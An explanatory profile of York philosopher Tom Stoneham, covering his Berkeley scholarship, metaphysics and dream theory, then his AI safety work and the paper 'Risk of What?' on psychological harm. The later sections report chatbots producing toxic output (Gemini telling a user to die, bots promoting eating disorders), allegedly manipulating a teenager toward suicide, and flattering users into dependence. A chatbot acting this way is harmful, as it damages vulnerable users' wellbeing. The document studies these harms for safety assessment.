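# Tom Stoneham: from Berkeley scholarship to the ethics of AI safety

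## Who is Tom Stoneham, and what did he work on before AI?

Tom Stoneham is Professor of Philosophy at the University of York and, since 2024, Ethics Lead of SAINTS, a York centre that trains doctoral students in safe AI. Before turning to AI, he spent some thirty years working on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics, and George Berkeley (1685–1753), the Irish philosopher who denied that matter exists. His questions included whether a table depends on a mind, how people know what they think, what dreams are, and whether there might have been nothing at all. In his University of York research profile, he describes "a sharp turn to practical philosophy", which he attributes to the rapid arrival of AI in people's lives.

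Stoneham took an MPhil and a PhD at Birkbeck College, London, according to a University of York interview page, and finished the doctorate, on self-knowledge, in 1995. He started teaching at Oxford as a junior lecturer in 1994 and became fellow and tutor in philosophy at Merton College in 1996. He moved to York in 2000. According to his staff page, he became Reader (the British rank just below professor) in 2004 and Professor in 2008, and was Head of the Department of Philosophy from 2006 to 2014 and again from 2020 to 2024. Between the two headships, from January 2015 to August 2020, he was the first Dean of the York Graduate Research School, a graduate school for the whole university. He is President of the International Berkeley Society.

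Stoneham's doctoral topic was self-knowledge, which raises the question of how people can know their own beliefs and wishes, apparently without consulting any evidence. His paper "On Believing That I Am Thinking" (1998), whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, argues that a belief about one's own present attitude is always true. If Anna believes that she now hopes for rain, then she does hope for rain. On his view, this is because the believing entails the hoping, much as knowing that it is raining entails that it is raining, and not because Anna has an infallible inner sense. The thesis covers beliefs, not what people say about themselves, so a man who says he trusts his brother but hides his valuables from him is not yet a counterexample. Stoneham can deny that the man believes what he says. Much of the difficulty remains, though, because one still needs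 a way to tell when people really believe what they say about themselves.

### Immaterialism and *Berkeley's World*

Immaterialism is Berkeley's view that only minds and their ideas exist, and that ordinary objects do not exist apart from minds. He argued for it briefly in the fourth section of his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* treats as the core of his case. Berkeley says that we perceive houses, mountains and rivers by the senses, but asks, "what do we perceive besides our own ideas or sensations?" Since ideas cannot exist without a mind that perceives them, he concludes that houses, mountains and rivers cannot either.

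*Berkeley's Argument for Immaterialism* explains that Berkeley accepted tables, trees and an external world, though people often take his immaterialism to mean that there are no houses. He thought these things depended on God, not on human minds, singly or together. He rejected matter, the unperceivable stuff that, on his opponents' theory, lies behind the colours and shapes we perceive. He thought belief in matter led straight to scepticism, because if real things are distinct from ideas, and we only ever perceive ideas, we can know nothing about real things.

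Few philosophers have followed Berkeley. Dávid Bartha complains in *Stoneham és a Berkeley-labirintus* (2011), a Hungarian review of Stoneham's first book, that teachers tend to use Berkeley as a bridge between John Locke and David Hume, or as a supply of bad arguments for students to take apart. In that book, *Berkeley's World* (2002), Stoneham tries to persuade philosophers who do not specialise in the period to take Berkeley more seriously. He bases it on the *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), in which Hylas defends matter and Philonous, who speaks for Berkeley, talks him out of it.

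The choice of text is unusual, because many scholars regard the *Dialogues* as a popular version of the *Principles*. Stoneham thinks the *Dialogues* is the more mature work. According to Bartha, he finds a fuller argument in the first dialogue that the things we perceive are ideas, and defences of immaterialism in the third that the *Principles* lacks. The *Dialogues* also omits the attack on abstract ideas that is prominent in the introduction to the earlier *Principles*. Stoneham explains that Berkeley had found an argument for immaterialism that did not need it. Stoneham makes almost no use of Berkeley's private notebooks. Where the published works have a gap, he fills it as one would for a living colleague, with the most sensible thing Berkeley could have said.

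Everything then depends on what Stoneham calls the simplest model of perception. On this model, to perceive something is just to stand in a relation to it, as one thing stands to the left of another. The relation holds between a mind and the thing perceived, with no inner picture between them and no mental act that has qualities of its own. Two perceptions can therefore differ only if their perceivers or their objects differ. Seeing red is unlike seeing green only because red is unlike green. It also follows that nobody can be wrong about what they immediately perceive, since the object alone determines what the perception is like. Six years later, in *A Neglected Account of Perception*, Stoneham (2008) described a view of this kind as one that philosophers easily overlook. On that view, there are no perceptual experiences, only perceivers who stand in a relation to things.

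On Stoneham's reading of Berkeley, mistakes come from inference. In Berkeley's example, a man in his study hears a rumble and says that he hears a coach. Strictly, he hears only the sound and infers the coach from past experience, so he can be wrong about the coach but not about the sound. This makes Berkeley a realist about qualities like the rumble, which the listener finds and does not make, and an anti-realist about the sorting of those qualities into coaches, cherries and other things. People sort them by convention, which at best yields predictions that keep working.

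On Stoneham's reading of Berkeley, a table can be real even though it depends on a mind. The ideas that make up the physical world are themselves physical, in the sense that they are not mental. They are distinct from the mind that perceives them, although they could not exist without a perceiver. Most readers instead picture Berkeley's ideas as items inside the head, so he seems to have moved the outer world into the mind. Stoneham's reading sounds contradictory only to someone who assumes that whatever is real must be independent of minds, or that whatever is exactly as it seems must be mental. A follower of Berkeley can reject both assumptions, but must also accept that a toothache is no more mental than the colour of a wall, because Berkeley uses "idea" and "sensation" as synonyms.

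Stoneham argued for the same reading more informally on a blog for the students on his Berkeley module, which he announced in his *Philosophy Blog* (2003). One theory he argued against there was that ideas are ways of perceiving, so that to see red is to "perceive redly" and there need not be a red object. Someone who believes in matter can accept this, because material things like walls would still exist. But Berkeley holds that there are only minds and ideas, so if ideas were merely states of minds, there would be no trees or tables.

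Stoneham also argued against the reading on which real things are originals, or archetypes, in the mind of God, and our ideas are copies. On that reading we would still not perceive real things directly, although they would be in God's mind instead of being made of matter. Philonous mentions archetypes when Hylas asks how two people can see the same thing. But in *Another post on Archetypes* (2004) Stoneham points out that Philonous says only that Hylas "may suppose" one, to humour a stubborn opponent. Philonous's official answer is that the ordinary meaning of "the same thing" is less strict than Hylas's question assumes. An earlier post on bodily action gives some idea of what a shared object then amounts to. When a woman waves, part of what it is for her arm to move is that people in the right place see it move.

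The reviewers were interested but not persuaded. Jesseph (2004), reviewing *Berkeley's World* for the *Philosophical Review*, called it "a puzzling book", because Stoneham insists that readers must address the whole of Berkeley's thought but works almost entirely from a single book that most scholars think does not contain all of it. Jesseph thought it reasonably successful as an introduction for advanced students, with significant shortcomings. Bartha likes the simplest model because it is economical and gives the mind direct access to the world, but he objects that Berkeley never states it. He admires Stoneham's boldness in building so much on so little textual evidence, and notes that by the third part of the book Stoneham is often saying what Berkeley should have replied.

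Bartha, following Jesseph, also asks how the model can account for hallucination. This seems the more serious worry, since it would remain even if Berkeley had written the model down. When Macbeth sees a dagger, the model requires an object that he sees, and Berkeley can say that this object is an idea like any other. But then nothing in the seeing distinguishes Macbeth's dagger from one in a shop window, so the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how the ideas fit together. In *Berkeley and Collier*, Stoneham (2021) compares how Berkeley and Arthur Collier (1680–1732), a contemporary who also defended a form of immaterialism, distinguish perception from imagination. He concedes that neither had a fully adequate account of imagination.

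Bartha reports that Stoneham judges Berkeley's attack on matter a success but then, rather abruptly, abandons Berkeley at the end. Berkeley had promised to side with common sense, but he manages to be a realist only about ideas, not about tables. In the publisher's milder description of *Berkeley's World*, the weaknesses lie in the details and the big picture of immaterialism is no more implausible than its materialist rivals, though it is debatable whether realism about tables is a detail.

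### Seeing a chair

In "Some Issues in Berkeley's Account of Sense Perception" (2018), Stoneham returned to Berkeley's account of ordinary objects, in which three claims seem to conflict. Berkeley holds that we perceive by the senses only what we perceive immediately, and that we perceive chairs. But he also holds that a chair is a collection of ideas, most of which (the underside, the back, the weight, the look of it from across the room) nobody is perceiving at a given moment.

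Stoneham rejects George Pitcher's 1986 suggestion that Berkeley did not mean it as strictly true that we perceive ordinary objects. He then takes up a dispute about the word "immediately". Georges Dicker, in *Berkeley on immediate perception* (2006), maintains that Berkeley shifts between a psychological sense of the word and an epistemic one, roughly between how a perception arises and what it entitles us to know. George Pappas denies that Berkeley used either sense. According to Hight's summary in *Berkeley's Three Dialogues*, Stoneham proposes that a person can perceive an object without perceiving even most of the ideas that make it up. Seeing the front of a house, for example, ordinarily counts as seeing the house.

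Hight calls this a more reasonable position to attribute to Berkeley. It removes the demand that one perceive the whole chair, but it is a weaker answer to Brook (2005), who argues that anyone who takes objects to be bundles of ideas cannot also say that we perceive them immediately. For Berkeley, immediate perception must not draw on the concept of the object. Seeing a brown patch needs no concept, but that leaves the question of what makes the patch part of a chair, if convention decides which ideas belong together. *Berkeley on Ordinary Objects* (2011) gives some plausible rules of thumb for which collections of ideas count as things, but says that they fall short of a full theory. Stoneham can reply that seeing part of a chair is different from judging it to be part of a chair. That seems right, but it makes the chair itself depend on something other than perception, which is close to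 where Bartha thought the 2002 book had left Berkeley.

### The subtraction argument

Berkeley denied that matter exists, but he accepted that ordinary objects such as furniture do. With David Efird, a colleague in the York department, Stoneham defended metaphysical nihilism, the thesis that there might have been no concrete objects at all. The thesis bears on the question of why there is something rather than nothing. If an empty world is impossible, the question has a trivial answer, because there had to be something.

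Their main defence was *The subtraction argument for metaphysical nihilism* (2005). In the same year Efird and Stoneham, in *Genuine Modal Realism and the Empty World*, restated the argument and tried it against a theory of possibility that seems to rule its conclusion out. The argument comes from Thomas Baldwin, who published it in 1996 with three premises:

1. There might have been only a finite number of concrete objects.
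2. Each of those objects might not have existed.
3. The absence of any one of them does not require some other such object to exist.

Efird and Stoneham combine the last two premises into one: if there are some concrete objects, there could have been fewer of them and no others. They then argue in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. If one world contains just two concrete objects, a stone and a cup, there is a second world that lacks the stone and contains nothing new, so it contains either the cup or nothing. If it contains the cup, applying the premise again gives a world with no concrete objects. The argument only compares worlds, so nobody has to remove objects from one. The first world must contain finitely many objects because an infinite supply would never run out, and new objects are ruled out because otherwise a replacement could appear at every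 step.

The argument depends mostly on that ban. Someone who thinks that no particular concrete thing has to exist, but that there must always be at least one, will accept every subtraction except the last. Efird and Stoneham say that the premise is plausible before any theory, and they add a methodological rule they call Hume's razor: do not multiply necessities beyond need. Under this rule, anyone who says that something concrete had to exist is adding a necessity and must justify it.

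The American philosopher David Lewis believed he had an argument that no possible world is empty. On his theory, genuine modal realism, other possible worlds are as real as ours, and each is just the sum of the things in it, all related in space and time. Lewis wrote that a world "is not like a bottle that might hold no beer", since nothing would remain if its contents were removed.

Efird and Stoneham offer two ways to add an empty world to this theory without altering the rest. The first relies on their definition of a concrete object as one with a location in space and time, some intrinsic quality and a natural boundary. Bare points of spacetime have no intrinsic qualities, so a world of such points contains nothing concrete, and Lewis allowed for a world with only a single point. But on this option there still had to be something, if only a point, and that is another necessity without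 a reason. They prefer the second way, which is to posit a "null individual", an object that only happens to have a location in space and time. It is part of other worlds too, but in the empty world it is the only part and has no location.

This adds an extra kind of entity to Lewis's theory. Efird and Stoneham argue that he can accept it because he already accepts a world for every kind of thing there could be, including dragons and unicorns, whereas his theory leaves no room for brute facts about what must exist. The argument is clever, but Lewis had also written that "nothing isn't a very minimal something", and the null individual looks much like one, so his followers may reasonably object. Efird and Stoneham call their conclusion tentative and take no side on whether Lewis's theory is true.

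Lee, a later critic, makes the opposite objection in *Here Goes Nothing*. He considers their argument the best-developed of its kind but thinks it proves more than they said. He argues that a whole spacetime is a concrete thing that one can subtract like any other, so there might have been no space or time either.

### Dreams without dreaming

Dreams are a problem for any theory that treats perceiving as simply contact with things, because dreamers seem to see things vividly when they are in contact with nothing of the sort. Stoneham (2017), in *Dreaming, Phenomenal Character, and Acquaintance*, a chapter he published in 2019, proposes that dreams are not experiences we have during sleep. On the standard model, a sleeper has an experience, stores it in memory, then recalls and reports it on waking. On Stoneham's alternative, the sleeper senses only real things, such as indigestion, cold or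 a noise in the street, and registers them badly. On waking, he unknowingly makes up a story to explain his confused state, drawing much of the plot from his culture. The usual evidence for the standard model is the dreamer's own memory, which is itself in dispute. Better evidence comes from Stephen LaBerge, who from 1980 had expert lucid dreamers (people who know that they are dreaming) signal from sleep with agreed eye movements. Stoneham replies that if the signallers are in some odd way awake, their signals are not evidence about ordinary dreams. If they are asleep, they have learned to do something unusual in their sleep, as children learn not to roll out of bed, and we need not explain it by a conscious experience. He does not claim to have refuted the standard model. He thinks the two models explain the facts about equally well, and that philosophers who already explain perception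 by contact with things have a reason to choose his. Readers who don't hold that view of perception have less reason to choose it.

Stoneham told the University of York that he also wanted this research to give a theoretical basis to treatments for nightmares and flashbacks that do not require patients to recount their experiences. He said he sometimes helps train clinicians who work with complex trauma, many of whom treat refugees from war zones or survivors of torture and sexual abuse. Meeting clinicians was the most rewarding part of the work, he said, and also the hardest, because it reminded him that academic interests "may be irrelevant to them". "The Ethics of Trauma Memory" (2024), which PhilPeople lists among his papers, argues that people often ask trauma sufferers for details they do not need, that asking can do the sufferer significant harm, and that it is plausibly unethical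 to ask when both are true. According to the abstract, both are true in the predominant forms of psychotherapy.

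## How did he come to work with York's AI safety engineers?

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at York, was publishing on machines and moral responsibility by 2018. Stoneham's first documented role in the engineers' work came at least three years later, on the advisory panel of a project that the university announced in November 2021. By the spring of 2023 he was on the team bidding for SAINTS, and in April 2024 he became one of its investigators and its Ethics Lead. It is unclear how he and the engineers first began working together, but the most likely route is through his own department, where other philosophers were already working with them while he was its head.

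### AAIP and safety cases

Habli and his colleagues worked in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which studied how to give people justified confidence, or assurance, that robots and other autonomous systems are safe. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds work on engineering safety, set up the programme with the University of York in 2018. In its news release *Researchers to develop framework to determine legal and moral responsibilities* (2021), the university valued the partnership at £12 million. AAIP has since become the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. In *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*, the Foundation lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, but also calls the centre a £10 million partnership. These figures seem to cover overlapping periods, so they are hard to add up.

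Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and defence often provide assurance by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Suppose a hospital wants a driverless shuttle to run between two of its buildings. The safety case starts from the claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe on that route. The engineers break this into smaller claims, such as that the shuttle detects people on crossings and can stop in time on a wet road, and support each one with evidence such as test results. An assessor can then look for gaps, such as a lack of tests at night or with wheelchair users. The argument holds only for the conditions it describes, so the hospital would need a new one before sending the shuttle into town.

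AI makes such arguments harder to maintain, because both the system and its surroundings may keep changing. The SAINTS team gave an example in its outline proposal, published by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, 2023), the public body that distributes much of the government's research money. An AI service that screens people for cancer would have to adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge. Its users would also change as they learned how far to trust it. A safety case that was sound on the first day might therefore be wrong a year later. The team also wanted the service to avoid building in racial or economic inequalities in health, which the total number of missed tumours would not reveal.

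John McDermid, Professor of Software Engineering at York since 1987, directed AAIP. He was still directing its successor in December 2025. In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025) that month, he recalled starting work on safety-critical software around forty years earlier by analysing a 5,000-line program. Habli was AAIP's research director and had worked with the NHS on assuring digital systems in medicine. Zoe Porter, an ethicist in the programme, had been chief speechwriter at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator. She took her doctorate in Stoneham's department while working for the engineers.

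### Why the engineers wanted philosophers

Part of the reason is the word "acceptably". Engineers can estimate how often a shuttle will hit somebody, but it is a moral question whether that is rare enough, or whether pedestrians should bear a risk for the benefit of passengers. The other difficulty was responsibility, on which the York group spent the most effort. When the university announced the 2021 project, Porter said that replacing a human with a decision-making machine disrupts the usual ways of deciding who is responsible.

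In her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a woman whose self-driving car takes a detour down a street where trees cast striped shadows on the road. A child runs out. The shadows delay the car's sensors by a few seconds, and the car hands control to the woman too late for her to take over. It hits and injures the child. The woman did not control the car at that moment and did not foresee the accident, and much the same may be true of the car's designers. Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as conditions of moral responsibility, so some conclude that nobody is responsible for harms like this one. They call this a "responsibility gap".

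Porter denies that the conclusion follows. She traces responsibility back to the decision to delegate the task to a machine, in which both the user and the people who designed and approved the machine took part. The harm is attributable to all of them, but they are not necessarily to blame for it. They are to blame if they were negligent, and can be even if they were not, when the purpose of delegating did not justify imposing the risk. Porter accepts that this is a strict view. But it suits safety engineering rather well, because a safety case is meant to support the decision to put a system into service. If she is right, the safety case must justify the system's purpose as well as its accident rate.

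### The responsibility project

The 2021 project, Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, received £700,000 from UKRI and was to run for 30 months under Habli. According to the University of York, philosophers and lawyers would first clarify what responsibility means and where gaps in it seem to appear. Researchers would then adapt the methods engineers use to assure high-risk systems, so that people could be confident of tracing responsibility for a given system. Finally, the team would develop a practical method and test it on real cases with partners including the NHS and the self-driving car company Wayve. Habli said the project aimed for trust and transparency rather than blame.

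The University of York's *Project team* lists eight researchers, including McDermid, Porter and two philosophers from Stoneham's department: Annette Zimmermann, who works on the politics of AI, and Paul Noordhof, who works on causation and the philosophy of mind. Stoneham was on the project's panel of ten outside experts, not on the team itself. The panel also included a computer scientist from NASA, a security specialist from Jaguar Land Rover and several professors of law. The list is undated, but it describes the panel's advice as still to come, so he probably joined near the start.

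He was head of the philosophy department at the time, which may be why the team asked him. The university does not describe what any of the ten people on the advisory panel contributed, so it is hard to tell how much he did. He may have attended regular meetings or done little more than lend his name.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) has eight authors, including the York philosopher Noordhof. Readers who know of Stoneham's place on the panel might assume that he was the York philosopher involved. The paper separates four senses of "responsible": being a cause of something, having tasks or duties that go with a role, being liable to legal penalties, and being morally responsible. In its main example, a crewless ship collides with a crewed one and somebody dies. The ship's AI can be a cause of the collision and can have had the task of avoiding it, but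 only people and institutions can have had a duty to prevent it, or be liable or blameworthy.

Stoneham has only loose links with Porter, another York philosopher concerned with AI. He advised a project on which she was an investigator, and both were on the team that bid for SAINTS. But he did not supervise her doctorate. Porter thanks Noordhof and Stephen Holland as her supervisors, and McDermid and Habli for their encouragement and for releasing her from her AAIP duties for the last six weeks. Stoneham and Porter do not appear to have published together either. The recent work listed on his University of York profile includes nothing with her, and she wrote her papers from 2018 to 2020 on responsibility and the ethics of autonomous systems with Habli, McDermid and others.

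### SAINTS

SAINTS grew out of AAIP, whose team had seen a need for more people with doctorates in the safety assurance of AI, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. In April 2023 UKRI's panels chose 32 outline proposals for doctoral centres in AI to advance to full bids. York's proposal named a team of eleven under Habli, including McDermid, Porter and Stoneham. This is the first firmly dated evidence that Stoneham worked with the engineers as part of a team. UKRI eventually funded twelve centres for a total of £117 million. On 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, York announced that it had won one of them.

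The grant runs from 1 April 2024 to 30 September 2032. Stoneham, Habli and McDermid are among its nine investigators, but Porter is not. The centre planned to take twelve doctoral researchers a year for five years, spread across computer science, philosophy, sociology, law and economics, according to the University of York's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training* (2023). The first group was due to start in September 2024. On that timetable, the fifth would start in 2028 and complete a four-year doctorate as the grant ends.

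SAINTS trains these sixty people to design safe AI systems and to show that the systems remain safe in service. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* sets out two themes. The first is safety over a system's whole life, including how to retrain it safely and keep its safety case up to date as it changes. The second is the safety of systems that act with increasing independence. Students working on this theme might study how a car can hand control back to its driver safely, the step that went wrong in Porter's example, or how people can oversee a system whose workings they don't fully understand. All students take courses in the technical, legal, ethical and social sides of the subject and spend time with companies or other partners. Philosophers and lawyers who cannot program attend a "bootcamp" before they begin.

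The ethics lead's role is less clear. The University of York's *Posts about Staff*, on the centre's blog, introduces the people who lead on AI, research, law, equality and several other matters, but not Stoneham. The closest comparison is Jennifer Chubb, a sociologist who leads on responsible AI. In the University of York's *Meet Dr Jennifer Chubb*, she says she coordinates training in the subject and will help students plan how to do their own research responsibly. Phillip Morgan leads the legal part of the training. Stoneham presumably does something similar for the ethics courses, but that is a guess from his title.

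In January 2025, as Ethics Lead, Stoneham gave a webinar on the ethics of generative AI in research. The UK Council for Graduate Education's *Artificial Intelligence in Postgraduate Research* reports that almost 200 people attended. He is a former treasurer of the council, so he may have been invited as much for his years in graduate education as for his work with SAINTS.

Habli's idea of AI safety is close to the safety of aircraft or hospitals. In an interview on the centre's blog, he said that he was particularly interested in the "conceptual foundations of safety", and that working with philosophers had informed this interest. Asked about the future of AI, he said that billionaires and politicians might eventually "get bored of the existential risk narrative", the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and that others could then concentrate on its benefits and on reducing harm. He gave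 no argument for this hope in the interview, but it suggests what kind of safety centre Stoneham joined.

Stoneham attributes his change of direction to the rapid arrival of AI, an explanation that does not involve the engineers. On his University of York profile he adds that particular problems in AI ethics and data privacy motivate even his more abstract work on political legitimacy. He mentions SAINTS as a post he was about to take up, but leaves out AAIP and the responsibility project. His account explains why a philosopher of mind would change subject, but not why he would join a safety engineering centre, since many philosophers write about AI without doing so. The dates suggest that he was in contact with the engineers before AI's rapid arrival. If he joined the advisory panel near the start of the project, he was advising them before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought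 AI into widespread use.

By 2025 he had also written a paper with them, "Risk of What?", on which harms AI safety should cover. Its ten authors included seven of the nine SAINTS investigators, among them Stoneham, Habli and McDermid.

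## What did he and his colleagues say AI safety should protect against?

In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety should protect people from psychological as well as physical harm, but should not try to cover harms to society as a whole. The first author, Laura Fearnley, is a philosopher in York's computer science department, according to the White Rose University Consortium's staff profile, *Dr Laura Fearnley*. Stoneham is the third of ten authors, and the paper does not record who contributed what, so its claims can only be attributed to the group. The interest in psychological harm may have come from Stoneham, who had written about the harm of asking trauma sufferers for painful details, but it may equally have come from others. The group later deposited the January 2025 draft in a university repository as a preprint, and no journal or conference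 appears to have published it since.

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The word "use" matters because a system, such as the hospital shuttle, may be safe in one setting and unsafe in another.

As system safety spread through industries like nuclear power and aviation between the 1950s and the 1980s, engineers counted death, injury and damage to property as harm. They later added damage to the environment. Fearnley and colleagues think this focus on physical harm made sense, because almost everybody agrees that such harm is bad and investigators can usually observe and count it. Older systems also followed fixed rules within a single industry, so they could do little damage of other kinds. Safety researchers did study overloaded and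 tired pilots, but mostly because such pilots make dangerous mistakes.

AI systems can also cause systemic harm, which is widespread damage to communities, institutions or social structures. For example, algorithms can discriminate in court decisions, and misinformation can weaken democracy. By 2023 several organisations wanted AI safety to cover these harms. The British government's AI Safety Institute included influence on democracy and systemic discrimination among its concerns. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, asked for an "expansive" definition of AI safety and listed harms ranging from self-driving car crashes to poor working conditions in the AI industry.

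Fearnley and colleagues resist this for two reasons. First, systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so an engineer cannot tell how likely they are by examining a system's outputs. Second, "safety" would come to mean too much. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that the word now covered "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point about the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, which nobody expects to prevent discrimination or find work for people who lose their jobs. But the United States has another agency for workplace discrimination, so Albergotti's comparison is reassuring only if somebody else is dealing with the systemic harms of AI.

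### Why add psychological harm?

Fearnley and colleagues use social media as their precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological" and makes it an offence to knowingly send a false message, without a reasonable excuse, intending to cause its likely audience non-trivial harm. In 2024 Australia's parliament voted to ban children under 16 from social media. They admit the comparison with AI is imperfect, but social media and AI both reach people worldwide, collect a great deal of data and supply much of what people read and watch.

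The precedent shows that legislators take psychological harm seriously, but not that engineers can measure it, and recent litigation has not resolved that question either. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that Meta reached a settlement with dozens of American states in August 2026, while other suits over young people's mental health continued. Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection, which ended the second of the test trials in Los Angeles, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

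The paper describes three ways in which AI systems cause psychological harm. One is toxic content. When a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents, it told the user they were a burden on society and should die. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested three chatbots with phrases like "thinspiration" and found that they promoted eating disorders in response to 23 per cent of the prompts. Unhealthy bodies appeared in 32 per cent of the pictures that three image generators produced. These figures don't measure how the content affected anyone who saw it.

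AI systems can also manipulate people. A video service that learns from clicks may nudge a viewer to keep watching a long series he no longer enjoys. The paper's gravest example comes from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. She alleged that a chatbot had isolated him, deepened his depression and manipulated him into taking his life. The company denied the allegations.

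No jury will now decide whether she was right, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. The companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the filings, according to Fortune (2026). In October 2026 Character.AI went into bankruptcy and began looking for a buyer, as Dupré (2026) describes in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) names the lawsuits as part of the reason. Two days after the announcement, Oregon and other states asked for protections in any sale, partly because the company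 holds users' private conversations about their mental health, as Nguyen (2026) explains in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers in Character.AI*. The case is good evidence that alleged psychological harm can be costly for a company, but it remains weak evidence about what chatbots do to people.

To support this part of the argument, Fearnley and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act forbids manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, but that wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, not the law the EU adopted.

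Their last source of harm is cognitive burnout, which includes exhaustion, cynicism about one's job and doing it less well. Their example is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with NHS patients by telephone. Dora saves money, but if it takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. Burnt-out clinicians make more mistakes, so the psychological harm can lead to physical harm.

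### A bow-tie for a chatbot

To show how engineers might handle such harms, Fearnley and colleagues use bow-tie analysis, a method of mapping what could lead to an unwanted event and what could follow from it. The event goes in the middle of the diagram, with its causes fanning out to the left and its consequences to the right. Between the causes and the event, engineers place preventive controls, which are meant to stop it from happening. Between the event and its consequences they place reactive controls, which limit the damage afterwards. The examples they give for a chatbot run like this from left to right:

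| Cause | Preventive control | Event | Reactive control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers monitor the chatbot too little | More adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output | The chatbot produces toxic content | Limits on how much a user can interact with it | Minor or major psychological harm |

Suppose a girl with an eating disorder asks a chatbot for "thinspiration" and it praises fasting. Testers who had tried that word before release might have caught the fault. If they missed it, a limit on her use would not stop her reading the first reply, but she would see fewer later ones. Stoneham and his colleagues think repeated exposure is especially harmful to vulnerable people. A fuller diagram would add escalation factors, which are conditions that make a control fail. For example, users might invent a code word the testers do not know, so the developers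 would need a further control, such as updating their tests every month.

Treating poor monitoring as a cause also affects who is responsible. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that AI companies are morally responsible when use of their chatbots leads to harm, even though they cannot control every output, because they keep some control after release and can monitor what users do.

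A diagram like this helps a team notice missing controls, but it doesn't show how many users will be harmed or whether that number is acceptable. It is also no better suited to psychological harm than to other kinds. For example, an engineer could draw one for a recruitment tool that rejects qualified women, with skewed training data on the left and lost jobs on the right.

### Would any chatbot be safe?

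Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration and sadness as well as mental illness. They set the threshold low because a stricter one, such as a medical diagnosis, would leave out much of what users go through. But nearly every chatbot frustrates somebody, so it may seem that no chatbot could be safe on this definition.

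They reply that a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm, so it can still pose some risk. This is logically correct. A bruise is a physical harm, but nobody calls a car unsafe because a passenger might bruise her knee.

An assessor must then decide what counts as "acceptable", which is difficult. Imagine a chatbot with 100 million users that frustrates ten million of them and leads ten to harm themselves. If she multiplies likelihood by severity and adds up the results, the frustration outweighs the self-harm unless she counts self-harm as more than a million times worse. She can avoid this by judging each level of severity separately, which seems wiser, but she must still decide how much frustration is too much, and the paper gives no guidance on that. Habli says that acceptability is a social question, which the people affected, or representatives they trust, should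 help to answer. Those people are fairly easy to find for a driverless hospital shuttle, but not for a chatbot with users all over the world.

Distress is also an imperfect sign of harm. A chatbot that correctly tells a student her proof is wrong may upset her and do her good. The appeal to acceptable risk can account for that case, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that flatters her until she depends on it, since she may enjoy the flattery. Fearnley and colleagues themselves list "cognitive atrophy" among the harms to assess, although people can lose a skill without suffering or even noticing.

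### Are psychological harms easier to assess?

The practical case for including psychological harm but not systemic harm is that psychological harm is easier to assess. Stoneham and his colleagues point to two decades of progress in collecting mental health data and designing psychological tests. A psychologist can question the same people before and after they use a chatbot and compare them with people who did not use it, but no one can run such an experiment on a democracy.

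Two of the ten authors, Fearnley and Habli, were less encouraging later in 2025. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they note that current laws do not define psychological harm, which makes it "profoundly difficult" to determine which risks cause it. Some of the evidence they cite is also weaker than it sounds. They report that mental state deteriorated in over 34.4 per cent of participants who regularly talked to character-based chatbots, but these participants appear to have been simulated users. They also cite research that links reliance on chatbots with depression and loneliness. *Why we turn to AI systems*, an overview by the think tank CFG, points out that people increasingly turn to chatbots to manage distress they already have, which makes such links hard to interpret. Setzer, too, had been struggling with his mental health.

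Many psychological harms also build up slowly. Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that existing safety frameworks cover emotional harms narrowly or not at all, and that new ones must deal with effects that accumulate and change people's relationships and sense of who they are. A companion chatbot might gradually replace someone's friends without ever sending a message that a tester would object to. Similarly, the clinicians working alongside Dora suffer because of how the hospital divides up the work, not because of anything Dora says to patients. Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms partly because tests of a model's outputs do not reveal them, but they include burnout, which those tests do not reveal either.

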